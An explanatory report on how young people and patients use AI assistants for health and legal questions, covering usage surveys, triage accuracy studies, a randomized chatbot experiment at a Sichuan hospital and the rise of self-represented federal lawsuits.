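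Many young people have asked AI for advice. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. But in the United States, Britain and Canada, nearly half had used AI a few times at most in the past month.

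About 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friend had asked AI for advice, 61% of the sample would have both had a close friend and asked AI. So at least about nine in ten of those who asked AI for advice had a friend they might have asked instead. The figures don't show whether they would have asked that friend, and they may have been less likely to if the question was about the friend.

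### Separating new questions from moved ones

Like a clinic's records, an assistant's logs can't show how much of its use is new and how much replaces other sources. A rise in the number of questions doesn't settle this either, because people who switch from a search engine to ChatGPT add to ChatGPT's count even if they ask the same questions as before.

Asking users what they would have done has the same weakness here as in the telehealth companies' surveys. Beets and colleagues found that people who tend to look up medical information themselves were more willing to use a chatbot, while those who prefer to ask a specialist were less willing. This finding is equally consistent with assistants mainly replacing searches and with keen searchers adding an assistant to everything they already do.

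A randomised experiment could separate the two. Researchers would give an assistant to half of a group of people who do not already use one, then track every way in which both halves seek advice. Software on their phones could record searches and conversations with the assistant, and a short daily diary could cover friends, relatives and doctors. The diary should also ask about questions people had but never put to anyone. Suppose 1,000 people in each half produced these totals in four weeks:

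| Consultations | With an assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 5,000 | 0 |
| Search engine | 6,000 | 8,500 |
| Friends and family | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Doctors and nurses | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 13,000 | 11,000 |

The people with an assistant made 2,500 fewer searches and asked friends and family 500 fewer times, so 3,000 of their 5,000 conversations with the assistant replaced something else. The other 2,000, or 40%, were new. The assistant's log alone would contain the 5,000 conversations but not show how many were new.

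None of the usage figures above comes from an experiment like this, which would be hard to run well. Assistants are free, so many people in the group without an assistant would start using one. Researchers could instead pay existing users to give up their assistant for a month, but because they are used to asking, they might search more than people who never had one. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as one consultation, since six searches about the same rash may correspond to a single conversation with an assistant.

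When an assistant stops working for a few hours, a search company could run a cheaper test by measuring how far searches about symptoms rise above their usual level. If the outage prevents 1,000 conversations about symptoms and people make 600 extra searches, at least some of the other 400 conversations may have been new use. But some of the people who would have had those conversations will have phoned a friend, opened a rival assistant or waited until the service came back.

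## Self-diagnosis with search engines, symptom checkers and chatbots

Self-diagnosis means working out the cause of one's own symptoms without a clinician. People have long used search engines for this, as well as symptom checkers, which are websites or apps that list possible causes of the symptoms a user enters. Many now use chatbots. They usually also have to decide how urgently they need care and from whom, which clinicians call triage.

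### Three ways to measure accuracy

Researchers measure the accuracy of self-diagnosis in three ways. They can give a tool a full written description of a case and score its answer. They can give the tool to a member of the public and score what that person thinks is wrong. Or they can score the level of care the person chooses, such as staying at home, seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance.

A person can identify a relevant condition but choose the wrong level of care, or the reverse. One test case in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, extremely severe headache at the cinema. The doctors' list of relevant conditions includes meningitis and subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. If the student told a chatbot only that his head really hurt, read that he might have meningitis,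 and went to an urgent care clinic, he would score well on diagnosis because meningitis is on the list. But he would have chosen the wrong level of care, because a possible bleed needs a hospital emergency department. If he had blamed a migraine but called an ambulance, he would have been wrong about the cause but much safer. The chatbot might have got both the cause and the level of care right if he had given it the full description.

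In the simple model of when a question is worth asking, *q* is the chance that the answer improves what the person does. A tool's score on written cases is a poor guide to *q* unless ordinary people can get the same answers from it and act on them.

### Symptom checkers and search engines

Early research mostly tested the tools alone. *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015) tested 23 free symptom checkers on 45 standard cases. A researcher typed in every case, and most later studies copied that procedure, according to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*. The checkers listed the correct diagnosis first in 34% of tests and in their top 20 in 58%.

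Their triage advice was right in 57% of tests. They were right in 80% of emergencies but only 33% of cases that people could safely treat themselves, such as a viral cold. In about two thirds of these minor cases, they told people to seek care. Researchers repeated the exercise in 2020, and *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* reports a median triage accuracy of 55.8%, compared with 59.1% in 2015. The newer apps were less cautious and missed more than 40% of emergencies.

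In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) gave each of 5,000 American adults one of 48 short cases and asked them to imagine it happening to a close relative. Participants listed up to three possible causes and chose a level of care. They then searched the internet for an average of 12 minutes and answered again.

After the search, the share who listed the correct cause rose from 49.8% to 54.0%, while the share who chose the right level of care was essentially unchanged, at 74.5% before and 74.1% after. The level-of-care score is less impressive than it looks, because it counted only whether the person would seek care within a day or wait longer. Half the cases fell on each side, so random guessing would have scored about 50%.

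After searching, about 85% of people kept their original diagnosis, 9.6% went from wrong to right and 5.4% went from right to wrong. On triage, about as many people made a new mistake (6.6%) as corrected one (6.2%). The study had no comparison group that thought about the case for another 12 minutes without searching, so the small gain in diagnosis may not all have come from searching.

Before searching, participants in Levine and Mehrotra's study correctly diagnosed only 40.4% of emergencies but chose the right level of care in 87.0% of them. For cases suited to self-care, the figures were 67.4% and 69.3%. People often recognise that something is serious without knowing what it is, so a tool that helps them diagnose emergencies may do little to change where they seek care.

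These participants were imagining an illness, but *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching* (Martin, Quaye and colleagues, 2019) recruited 300 patients with new, less urgent symptoms in the waiting rooms of two Baltimore emergency departments. It randomly assigned them to search Google with its special health features, to search Google without those features, or not to search. Each patient then listed three possible diagnoses, and so did the clinician who saw them.

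In the two groups that searched, 27.0% and 28.3% of patients matched at least two of the clinician's diagnoses, compared with 23.8% in the group that did not search. The difference between searching and not searching could easily be chance. But the trial was small, and its confidence interval allows for a match rate among searchers of anywhere from about 18% to 40%. Nearly half the patients had already looked up their symptoms before they arrived, and the typical search in the waiting room lasted under four minutes. About 30% of patients and 30% of clinicians also left their third diagnosis blank, which made a match harder. So the trial shows that a quick extra search does little for someone already at the hospital, but it is weaker evidence about a person at home who has not yet looked anything up. Neither of these studies found that searching made people more anxious.

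### A trial of three chatbots

Bean and colleagues ran their trial between August and October 2024 with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant acted out one or two of ten medical scenarios as if they were at home. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

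The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group told to use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group relied on a search engine or what they already knew. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly.

| | Model alone names a relevant condition (%) | Model mentions one while chatting with a person (%) | Model alone recommends the right level of care (%) |
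|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in an average of 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies a rate of at most 48%. People using a chatbot chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was.

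The exchange failed at two points. First, some of the information never reached the model. Models mentioned a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average when given the full scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the opening message left out important details in 16 of them. The person added symptoms later in seven of those 16, either unprompted or because the model asked, but not in the other nine.

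Information was also lost between the conversations and people's final answers. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but at most 34.5% of final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions people then listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

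The models also made mistakes. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the scenario. Some users narrowed the conversation by asking, for example, whether stress could be the cause.

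The users were only partly responsible for this. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient, this simulated patient named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, well above the human result but far below 94.9%. Spreading a case over a conversation seems to lose information even when the patient writes fluently and has the scenario to hand. The simulated patients' results also didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard, so developers can't use them as a substitute for testing with people.

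A patient in pain knows more about it than a written scenario can convey, and has far more reason to read the answer carefully than a volunteer paid £2.25 to act out the scenario. But a patient may also be frightened, and has to put the symptoms into words, while the volunteers were given a written description. It's hard to say which of these differences matters more.

In another trial, participants only had to read the advice, without typing anything to get it. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, gave 600 people in Germany cases that real patients had written. Participants chose a level of care, saw either ChatGPT's answer or the results screen of Ada, a symptom checker, and chose again. Ada's results raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%. Accuracy was 54.8% before participants saw ChatGPT's answer and 54.2% after, even though ChatGPT had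 received the whole case.

One explanation is that people found ChatGPT's prose harder to use than Ada's screen. In separate interviews, some people said too much information overwhelmed them. Another is that ChatGPT's advice was no better than their own judgment. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found overlapping ranges of triage accuracy, 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople. The trial also used the March 2024 version of ChatGPT.

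### Newer models on their own

The chatbots in these trials are all well out of date. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP who co-authored the Bean trial argues that triage studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. The best-known study of that kind had no human users, so it doesn't settle whether the problems remain.

Mount Sinai researchers tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, by writing 60 cases and varying each in 16 ways. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the study the first independent safety evaluation of the product. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies and too much in 65% of non-urgent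 cases.

The 52% error rate for emergencies comes from 33 wrong answers to 64 variations of only four cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that these four, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes, were the only unambiguous emergencies among the 60 cases. They ran the basic version of all 60 through six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 81.8% of the answers fell within the acceptable range. This is well above the 56.3% that the models in the Bean trial averaged on their own, but the scoring was more generous because 24 of the cases allowed either of two levels of care.

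The answer format also made a large difference. In one asthma emergency, GPT-5.2 chose the correct option in only 4 of 25 attempts when it had to reply with a letter from A to D. When it could reply in sentences, it recommended emergency care all 25 times. But free text was not always better. Across the original 60 cases, sentence answers to messages written in a patient's style scored 78.7%, slightly below the 81.8%.

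For the four emergencies, 60% of the free-text answers said that the need for more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report. A doctor on the phone might do the same. But such advice works only if patients check, understand the result and act on it, and a test without patients can't measure whether they do.

### Assistants that ask first

Doctors do not expect patients to know which details matter, so they ask questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests of medical AI skip this step because they start from a question that someone has already organized. It cites a classic study in which the referral letter and the doctor's questions were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

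*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of having an AI assistant question users about their symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 American users of Fitbit, Google's fitness tracker, described their symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of an assistant built on Google's Gemini models. One was an ordinary chat that left users to decide what to mention. Two worked through the standard questions that doctors learn to ask, such as when the symptom started and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions.

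Some participants later reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and the researchers checked whether it was among the assistant's five suggestions. It was in 77.5% of cases when the assistant asked the standard questions and 72.1% when it chose its own, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, the versions that asked questions were 27.6% more accurate than the ordinary chat. If that is a relative gain, the ordinary chat was right about 59% of the time. The versions differed in their instructions, so the gain came from asking questions and didn't require a more knowledgeable model.

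Three family doctors also read transcripts of 517 conversations and wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses. The assistant's lists were more accurate, with 2.56 times the odds of including the right diagnosis. But the doctors had to rely on the assistant's questions and might have asked better ones.

SymptomAI probably understates how often people give too little information. Before scoring, the researchers dropped conversations in which the user wrote fewer than ten words and those that a language model classified as having too little information for any diagnosis. Only 1,228 people supplied a usable diagnosis, and some of them had seen a clinician before describing their symptoms, so they may have known what to mention. Most importantly, the study scored the assistant's list and did not measure what users believed afterwards or whether they chose the right level of care.

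*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on a smaller study, in which 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE, a Google system that takes a medical history, up to five days before an urgent appointment with a doctor. AMIE keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and chooses its next question to fill gaps in its information. Before it gives an assessment, it summarises the information it has gathered and invites the patient to correct it.

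AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. Those figures may be somewhat high, because the patients' doctors received AMIE's list before the appointment, and it could have influenced their diagnosis. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and a doctor watched each chat and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards. The study had no comparison group. It is good evidence that an assistant can take a useful history from a real patient, but these patients already had an appointment, so the study could not test whether they would have known to make one.

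People seem willing to answer a chatbot's questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 33 people as they asked a chatbot about their own health. The participants valued its questions even when these delayed the answer by several turns. Another 130 people used both an ordinary version of Gemini and one trained to ask for missing details, which showed its best answer so far in a side panel so that users did not have to wait until the end. They rated the second version more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them. Because people can be pleased with a wrong answer, these ratings don't show whether the answers were correct.

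### Whether better models will close the gap

The poor results in the Bean trial may have come from weak models, in which case they will disappear as models improve. They may instead have come from what people tell an assistant and what they take from its answer, which a more knowledgeable model would not fix.

SymptomAI suggests that an assistant can recover much of what people leave out if it asks, which favours the optimistic reading, at least for the first half of the exchange. But in the Bean trial, more was lost in the second half. Models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, while people included one in at most half as many final answers. The table gives rough estimates of what would happen if either rate improved.

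| Assistant mentions a relevant condition (%) | People who then take it up (%) | People who end up naming one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | 50 | 34 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 69 | 80 | 55 |
| 90 | 80 | 72 |

If an assistant never missed a relevant condition but people still accepted only half of what they read, they would identify a relevant condition 50% of the time, hardly better than the control group did with a search engine and their own knowledge.

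The two rates are probably linked, though. About two in three of the older models' suggestions were wrong, so people had to pick out the right one. A model that gave one well-supported answer would be easier to follow, so better models could raise both rates. Ada's results suggest that people change their minds when a tool gives them advice they can use. An assistant could also ask users what they plan to do next and correct them if they have misunderstood.

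None of the studies of newer systems measured whether this happens. A trial that did would recruit people with new symptoms of their own and give each person a current assistant that asks questions, the same assistant as an ordinary chat, or only their usual sources. It would record what they thought was wrong and where they planned to go for care. The choice of care should count for more than the diagnosis, since the student with the headache does not need to name his brain haemorrhage as long as he gets to hospital.

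## What patients do after asking

After asking an assistant about a symptom, some people may see a doctor when they otherwise wouldn't have, and others may not go when they needed to. People who were already going may ask the doctor for different things. The woman with the mole might book an appointment, decide that the mole can wait, or keep an appointment she already had and ask for a biopsy.

After asking an AI, patients may add or skip visits, which changes how many patients doctors see, or they may make new requests during a visit. A large experiment in a Chinese hospital provides good evidence on what happens during visits. The evidence on added and skipped visits is much weaker and comes mostly from search logs and surveys.

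### Searches before a visit

Long before chatbots existed, people looked up their symptoms before seeing a doctor. In *From Health Search to Health Care*, White and Horvitz studied searches from early 2011 by 9,740 people who had let Microsoft record their browsing. They identified each person's first search for a medical professional or facility, such as "dermatologist 98033", and compared the days before and after it. They scored each day by dividing its share of the period's symptom searches by its share of all searches, so a day with 3% of the symptom searches and 2% of all searches scored 1.5.

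Searches about symptoms rose around a person's first search for a doctor and then fell. Two to three weeks later, searches for harmless explanations, such as caffeine withdrawal for a headache, jumped. White and Horvitz suggest that by then many people had seen a doctor and been reassured. They counted only symptoms and conditions that the person had also typed in the same session as the search for a doctor, which creates part of the early peak. This filter doesn't explain the later jump, but no one can tell from the logs whether anyone saw a doctor.

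White and Horvitz also surveyed 489 Microsoft employees about their most recent visit to a medical facility. When asked what had finally made them go, 22% mentioned information they had found online. Among people who rated their own medical knowledge as low, 31% said a web search had influenced them, compared with 14% of those who rated it higher. Searching apparently led some people to see a doctor, or at least to go sooner. But the survey covered only people who had gone, so it missed anyone who read something reassuring and stayed home.

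### Visits skipped and visits added

Recent polls about AI have the opposite gap. In the Gallup survey, 14% of recent users said AI advice had led them to skip a visit, but the published results don't include how many saw a doctor only because of AI advice. The survey therefore gives a rough idea of *s* in the earlier break-even calculation, the share of conversations that replace a visit, but no idea of *f*, the share that prompt one.

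West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* contains the exact question, which refers to a provider "you otherwise would have seen". That wording should exclude people who never meant to go, but the answers still depend on people's guesses about what they would have done, as they did in the telehealth companies' surveys.

West Health also reports that 84% of recent users still saw a provider. Since 84% and 14% add up to 98%, the 84% are probably the people who said they hadn't skipped a visit. That group would include anyone who asked about protein and never considered seeing a doctor. The national number of adults who skipped a visit is also uncertain. Raynes and Maese estimate 14 million in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, but 14% of the 66 million users in West Health's release would be about 9 million.

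KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March. It found that 29% had asked AI about their physical health in the past year, and 16% had used it to help decide whether to seek care. Of those who had asked about their physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider. This figure doesn't measure how many visits people added or skipped because of AI, because a patient who asked about next week's appointment would have gone anyway, and someone who asked how to stretch a tight calf had no reason to go. The share may have been similar before chatbots. White and Horvitz cite a survey from that time in which just over half of the people who had diagnosed a condition online then saw a professional.

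Young adults were less likely to follow up with a doctor. According to KFF, 36% of adults under 30 had asked AI about their physical health, and 21% had asked and then not seen a doctor, which is more than half of those who asked. But 38% of users under 30 said that a major reason for asking was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, so many of those who didn't follow up may have been unable to see a doctor anyway.

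Skipping a visit can be a reasonable choice. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) describes Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week. She asks ChatGPT and Copilot whether an ailment justifies taking time off to see a doctor or whether she can keep an eye on it. Skipping the visit saves her half a day if the advice is good, but she may miss care she needs if it is bad. A poll would count either outcome as a skipped visit.

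In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore surveyed 297 people in May 2024, of whom 63 had used a chatbot for health information. About half of the 63 had followed its advice, and about a fifth had checked it against another source. Both shares were lower than for search engines. The sample is small, and "advice" could mean anything from changing a diet to calling a doctor.

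### Twenty-five patients over four weeks

*More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 patients in China who kept diaries of their AI use and medical visits for four weeks. The diaries contain examples of all three outcomes. One woman with an inflamed ear went straight to hospital after two Chinese assistants, Doubao and DeepSeek, advised an immediate examination. Another feared that doctors would judge her for needing a gynaecological check, but went for one after Doubao encouraged her. A third learnt from an assistant how to tell a temporary change in her body from a sign of disease, and decided that hers was temporary.

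Assistants also affected what patients accepted or requested from their doctors. When a doctor recommended light and ozone therapy for an infection, one patient asked an assistant, which told her that more than one seven-day course could do damage. She decided to stop after one course, and her doctor later agreed that she could. Another patient declined to schedule surgery on the day her doctor proposed it because she wanted to discuss it with an assistant and her family first. A woman who had regular scans for an ovarian cyst learnt from an assistant about hormone tests she had never considered.

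These cases show that each outcome can happen, but not how often. Cao and colleagues recruited people who already used AI, had an active health problem and expected several medical visits that month. Most were women in their twenties. Participants received $1.50 for each diary entry that described a consultation and nothing for days without one, which may have encouraged them to consult more.

### The Sichuan experiment

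*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, which randomly assigned access to a chatbot at a public hospital in Sichuan, in southwestern China. The study ran from 2 June to 3 July 2025. Patients there book directly with specialists, without seeing a family doctor first, and a consultation lasts about nine minutes. The average patient was 45, and 44% were farmers, so probably few used AI regularly.

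Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 117 of 179 physicians to an "exposed" group and the other 62 to an "unexposed" group, whose patients would not get the chatbot. Then, each time a patient booked online with an exposed physician, the system decided at random whether to send that patient a link to the chatbot. Patients typically booked about a day ahead, so they had time to describe their symptoms and read the reply.

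| Group | Physician | Chatbot link | Completed visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Exposed | Yes | 5,828 |
| Control | Exposed | No | 5,838 |
| Unexposed | Unexposed | No | 6,010 |

The main results compare the treatment and control groups, which together made 11,666 visits. Because both groups saw the same physicians, differences between physicians can't explain the results. Chen and colleagues used the unexposed group to check whether physicians who met patients with chatbot advice began to treat everyone differently, and found no sign that they did. Such a change would have affected the control group's care too, so the main comparison would have understated the chatbot's effect.

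Patients used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 treatment visits, or 17.1%. Users were more often young, male, employed and visiting for the first time. The table shows how offering the chatbot changed care, in percentage points, and the estimated effect of using it.

| Outcome of the visit | Average (%) | Effect of the offer | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87 | −4.6 | −27 |
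| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18 | −2.2 | −13 |
| Antibiotics | 13 | −1.5 | −9 |
| Any diagnostic test | 23 | +2.7 | +16 |
| Return to the hospital within two weeks | 16 | −1.2 | −7 |

The reduction in return visits is the weakest of these results. It was only marginally significant, and was no longer even marginally significant after Chen and colleagues accounted for similarities between patients of the same physician.

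Total spending, which averaged 206 yuan a visit, did not detectably change. Spending on medicines fell by about 7 yuan a visit and spending on tests rose by about 6, although the rise could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from a fall of about 15 yuan to a rise of about 14, so the experiment can't rule out a change of up to 7% in either direction.

### The effect of the offer and the effect of use

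The offer's effect is an average over everyone who received the link, including the large majority who ignored it. To estimate the effect of use, divide the effect of the offer by the share who used the chatbot:

4.6 ÷ 0.171 ≈ 27, and 2.7 ÷ 0.171 ≈ 16.

Suppose the hospital sends the link to 1,000 patients. About 171 use the chatbot, and 46 fewer of the 1,000 leave with a prescription. If the link made no difference to the 829 who ignored it, all 46 must be among the 171 users, or 27% of them.

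The estimate of the offer's effect is more reliable because it follows directly from the random assignment. The estimate of the effect of use depends on the assumption that the link had no effect on people who ignored it. But the hospital also sent these people a message encouraging them to use the tool before their visit, which may have led some to prepare questions on their own. If so, the true effect of use is smaller than estimated.

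A drop of 27 points is also very large given that in 81.5% of conversations, the patient sent one message and got one reply. The estimate applies only to the kind of patient who chose to use the chatbot. Patients who ignored it might have reacted differently if someone had made them use it.

It is unclear whether the change in care was good for patients. Doctors in China prescribe too many antibiotics, so some of the prescriptions that weren't written were probably unnecessary, but the hospital's records don't show which patients needed theirs. An unnecessary test is one hidden cost of asking, because the patient doesn't foresee it when she types her question and an insurer may pay for much of it.

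### One-sided advice

The changes in care match the advice patients received. Chen and colleagues analysed 1,192 exchanges between patients and the chatbot. In two-thirds, the patient described symptoms and asked what was wrong. Few patients mentioned medicines or tests, but the chatbot mentioned each in more than half of its replies. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to classify whether each mention recommended the medicine or test and whether it included a warning.

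| Topic | Patients who raised it (%) | Replies that raised it (%) | Mentions with a warning (%) | Mentions that recommended it without a warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 8.5 | 58.2 | 3.3 | 94.5 |
| Medicines in general | 11.4 | 58.9 | 69.7 | 19.1 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 0.8 | 11.0 | 90.8 | 3.8 |
| Antibiotics | 0.1 | 18.2 | 87.6 | 7.8 |

The chatbot recommended medicines in about 63% of its general mentions of them, usually with a warning. But a patient who had read several warnings about drugs and none about tests would plausibly be more willing to have a scan than to take a pill.

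Nobody recorded the consultations, so what patients said to their physicians can only be inferred from the results, which depended on the physician. Among physicians who said that medical knowledge patients bring from elsewhere is very helpful, the chatbot link raised testing by about 9 points and lowered prescribing by about 10. Among the rest, it raised testing by less than 1 point and lowered prescribing by about 3.5. Chen and colleagues point out that the increase in testing was concentrated among physicians who welcomed patients' input. That fits better with physicians agreeing to requests than with physicians ordering extra tests to protect themselves when a patient seems well informed and less deferential.

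### Liability or medical caution

Chen and colleagues attribute the one-sided advice largely to developers' concern about legal liability. A developer may be sued if its chatbot recommends a drug and the patient has a bad reaction, but the patient and the health system pay for an unnecessary scan. The version of OpenAI's published model guidelines that applied during the experiment listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of their objectives.

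Chen and colleagues also sent patients' opening messages to six widely used models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3. When the models mentioned a test, they recommended it without a warning 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. For medicines, the range was 10% to 56%. Chen and colleagues argue that the models would not differ so much if they reflected only the medical evidence, so the degree of caution must be a design choice.

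But ordinary medical caution could produce much of the same pattern. A doctor who had only a patient's short message would also hesitate to recommend an antibiotic, and might well suggest a blood test. The chatbot was most cautious about antibiotics, which doctors in China overprescribe, and traditional medicine, for which the evidence is less standardised. Medical caution would explain why it was most careful with these two, and there is no obvious reason why fear of lawsuits would have the same effect.

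The differences between models show that developers' choices matter, but they don't show why developers made those choices. The two OpenAI models among the six differed from each other, even though the same company would be liable for both. Some of the variation also comes from the scoring, because GPT-4o often wrote that "the doctor may prescribe" something, and this counted as a recommendation without a warning.

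Caution is a weaker explanation for why the chatbot so rarely warned about tests. Tests can produce false alarms, and some involve radiation or discomfort, so a careful doctor would mention a drawback more often than 3.3% of the time. Concern about liability would explain the omission, as would training on medical texts that recommend tests freely. The scoring probably also exaggerates the contrast, because it counted a reply that only listed tests and their purposes as recommending them.

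A developer worried about lawsuits would want its model to warn people against stopping a medicine as well as starting one. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes two suits against OpenAI. A Florida man alleges that he nearly died after a blood clot in his lung because ChatGPT had discouraged him from getting treatment. The family of a Seattle woman who died of epilepsy after tapering off her medication alleges that the AI gave her dangerous advice. Both suits date from 2026, so they can't have influenced a chatbot that patients used in 2025.

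The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the advice was one-sided and that care moved in the same direction, but only suggestive evidence that liability was the reason. Researchers could test the liability explanation by having doctors who face no legal risk answer the same patient messages, then scoring their replies in the same way. If the doctors warned about medicines and recommended tests as often as the chatbot did, liability wouldn't be needed to explain the chatbot's advice.

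### What patients and physicians thought of the visits

In a survey after the visit, 83.3% of patients who received the chatbot link were very satisfied, compared with about 86% in the other two groups, a difference that could be due to chance. Those with the link were also somewhat less likely to say that communication with the physician had gone very smoothly. The clearest difference was that 84.5% of them intended to follow the physician's advice fully, compared with about 90% of the others.

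However, only 13% of patients answered the survey, and the rate was lower in the treatment group (11%) than in the control group (13.5%). If satisfied patients were less likely to reply when they had the chatbot link, the differences in survey answers could appear even if the chatbot had no effect on patients' opinions. Hospital records, which cover all patients, show no meaningful difference between the groups in whether patients bought the medicines or completed the tests that physicians ordered. Patients may have become more sceptical without acting on it, or those who answered the survey may not have been representative.

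Almost all the physicians answered a separate survey. Exposed physicians were more likely than unexposed ones to say that their patients described symptoms very clearly (24.8% against 19.4%) and that communication was very smooth (36.7% against 30.6%). They were less likely to say that their patients were very compliant. Similarly, in diaries collected by Cao and colleagues, 18 of the 25 patients said AI had helped them describe their symptoms. Bobby Mukkamala, president of the American Medical Association, told Swenson and Sanders that he loves it when patients who have used AI arrive with "more evolved questions".

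The physicians' answers are still weak evidence. With 171 respondents, a gap of five or six points reflects the answers of only a few people. Exposed physicians also saw a chatbot user in only about one in twelve visits booked online, which seems too few to change their general impression of their patients much.

### Why the trial cannot count visits

Every patient in the Sichuan experiment had already booked an appointment before receiving the link, so the trial could not include people who would ask the chatbot about a symptom before deciding whether to book. Its data therefore can't be used to separate new visits from replaced ones, as telehealth researchers did.

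The trial could detect one kind of skipped visit, in which a patient reads the chatbot's reply and then misses a booked appointment. Patients missed 6.6% of appointments, and the link made no difference to this rate. But they had already paid, so they had more reason to go than someone still deciding whether to book.

Chen and colleagues also followed the patients from October to December 2025. They found no lasting change in physicians' habits after the experiment ended, and the difference in prescribing between the two groups of patients had disappeared. Visits by patients who had received the link were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, though the difference was only marginally significant. These patients may have remembered the advice or gone on to consult other assistants.

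About 46% of the patients returned to the hospital during those three months, and the average across all patients was 1.24 visits. Those who had received the chatbot link averaged 0.01 fewer visits than those who had not, with a margin of error of about 0.09. The link expired after the original appointment, so this difference measures the lasting effect of one offer, which most patients ignored, rather than the effect of having an assistant available whenever a new symptom appears.

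## Lawsuits and complaints when legal help is nearly free

People can get further alone with a legal grievance than with a medical problem. A patient who consults an assistant still needs a doctor to order a scan, but an assistant can both explain the law and write the complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. Drafting a complaint used to require paying a lawyer or spending many evenings on it. Judges, court staff and the other side still have to spend time reading it, a burden the person who sues doesn't feel.

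Courts record every case, so researchers can count lawsuits more easily than doctor's visits that follow a conversation with an AI assistant.

### More people suing without a lawyer

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, about 11% of cases each year had a self-represented party. The share was still 11.4% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of cases with a self-represented party averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025.

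Almost all the growth came from people bringing cases. Self-represented plaintiffs filed about 19,700 cases a year between 2015 and 2022 and 39,167 in 2025, while the number of people defending themselves fell slightly.

The growth was also concentrated in formulaic types of case. Shah and Levy ranked 86 types by how often people had represented themselves before AI, and split them into a "simple" half and a "complex" half. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple half, which includes civil rights, foreclosure and job discrimination, but barely changed in the complex half, which includes patents and product liability. In the simple half, 63% of cases belong to types with a standard federal complaint form, compared with none in the complex half. An assistant can help someone describe an unfair dismissal, but a patent case also needs expert witnesses and months of exchanging evidence.

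*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found nearly the same rise in about 2.8 million cases. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% after it. Both studies use the same federal database, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had used separate data.

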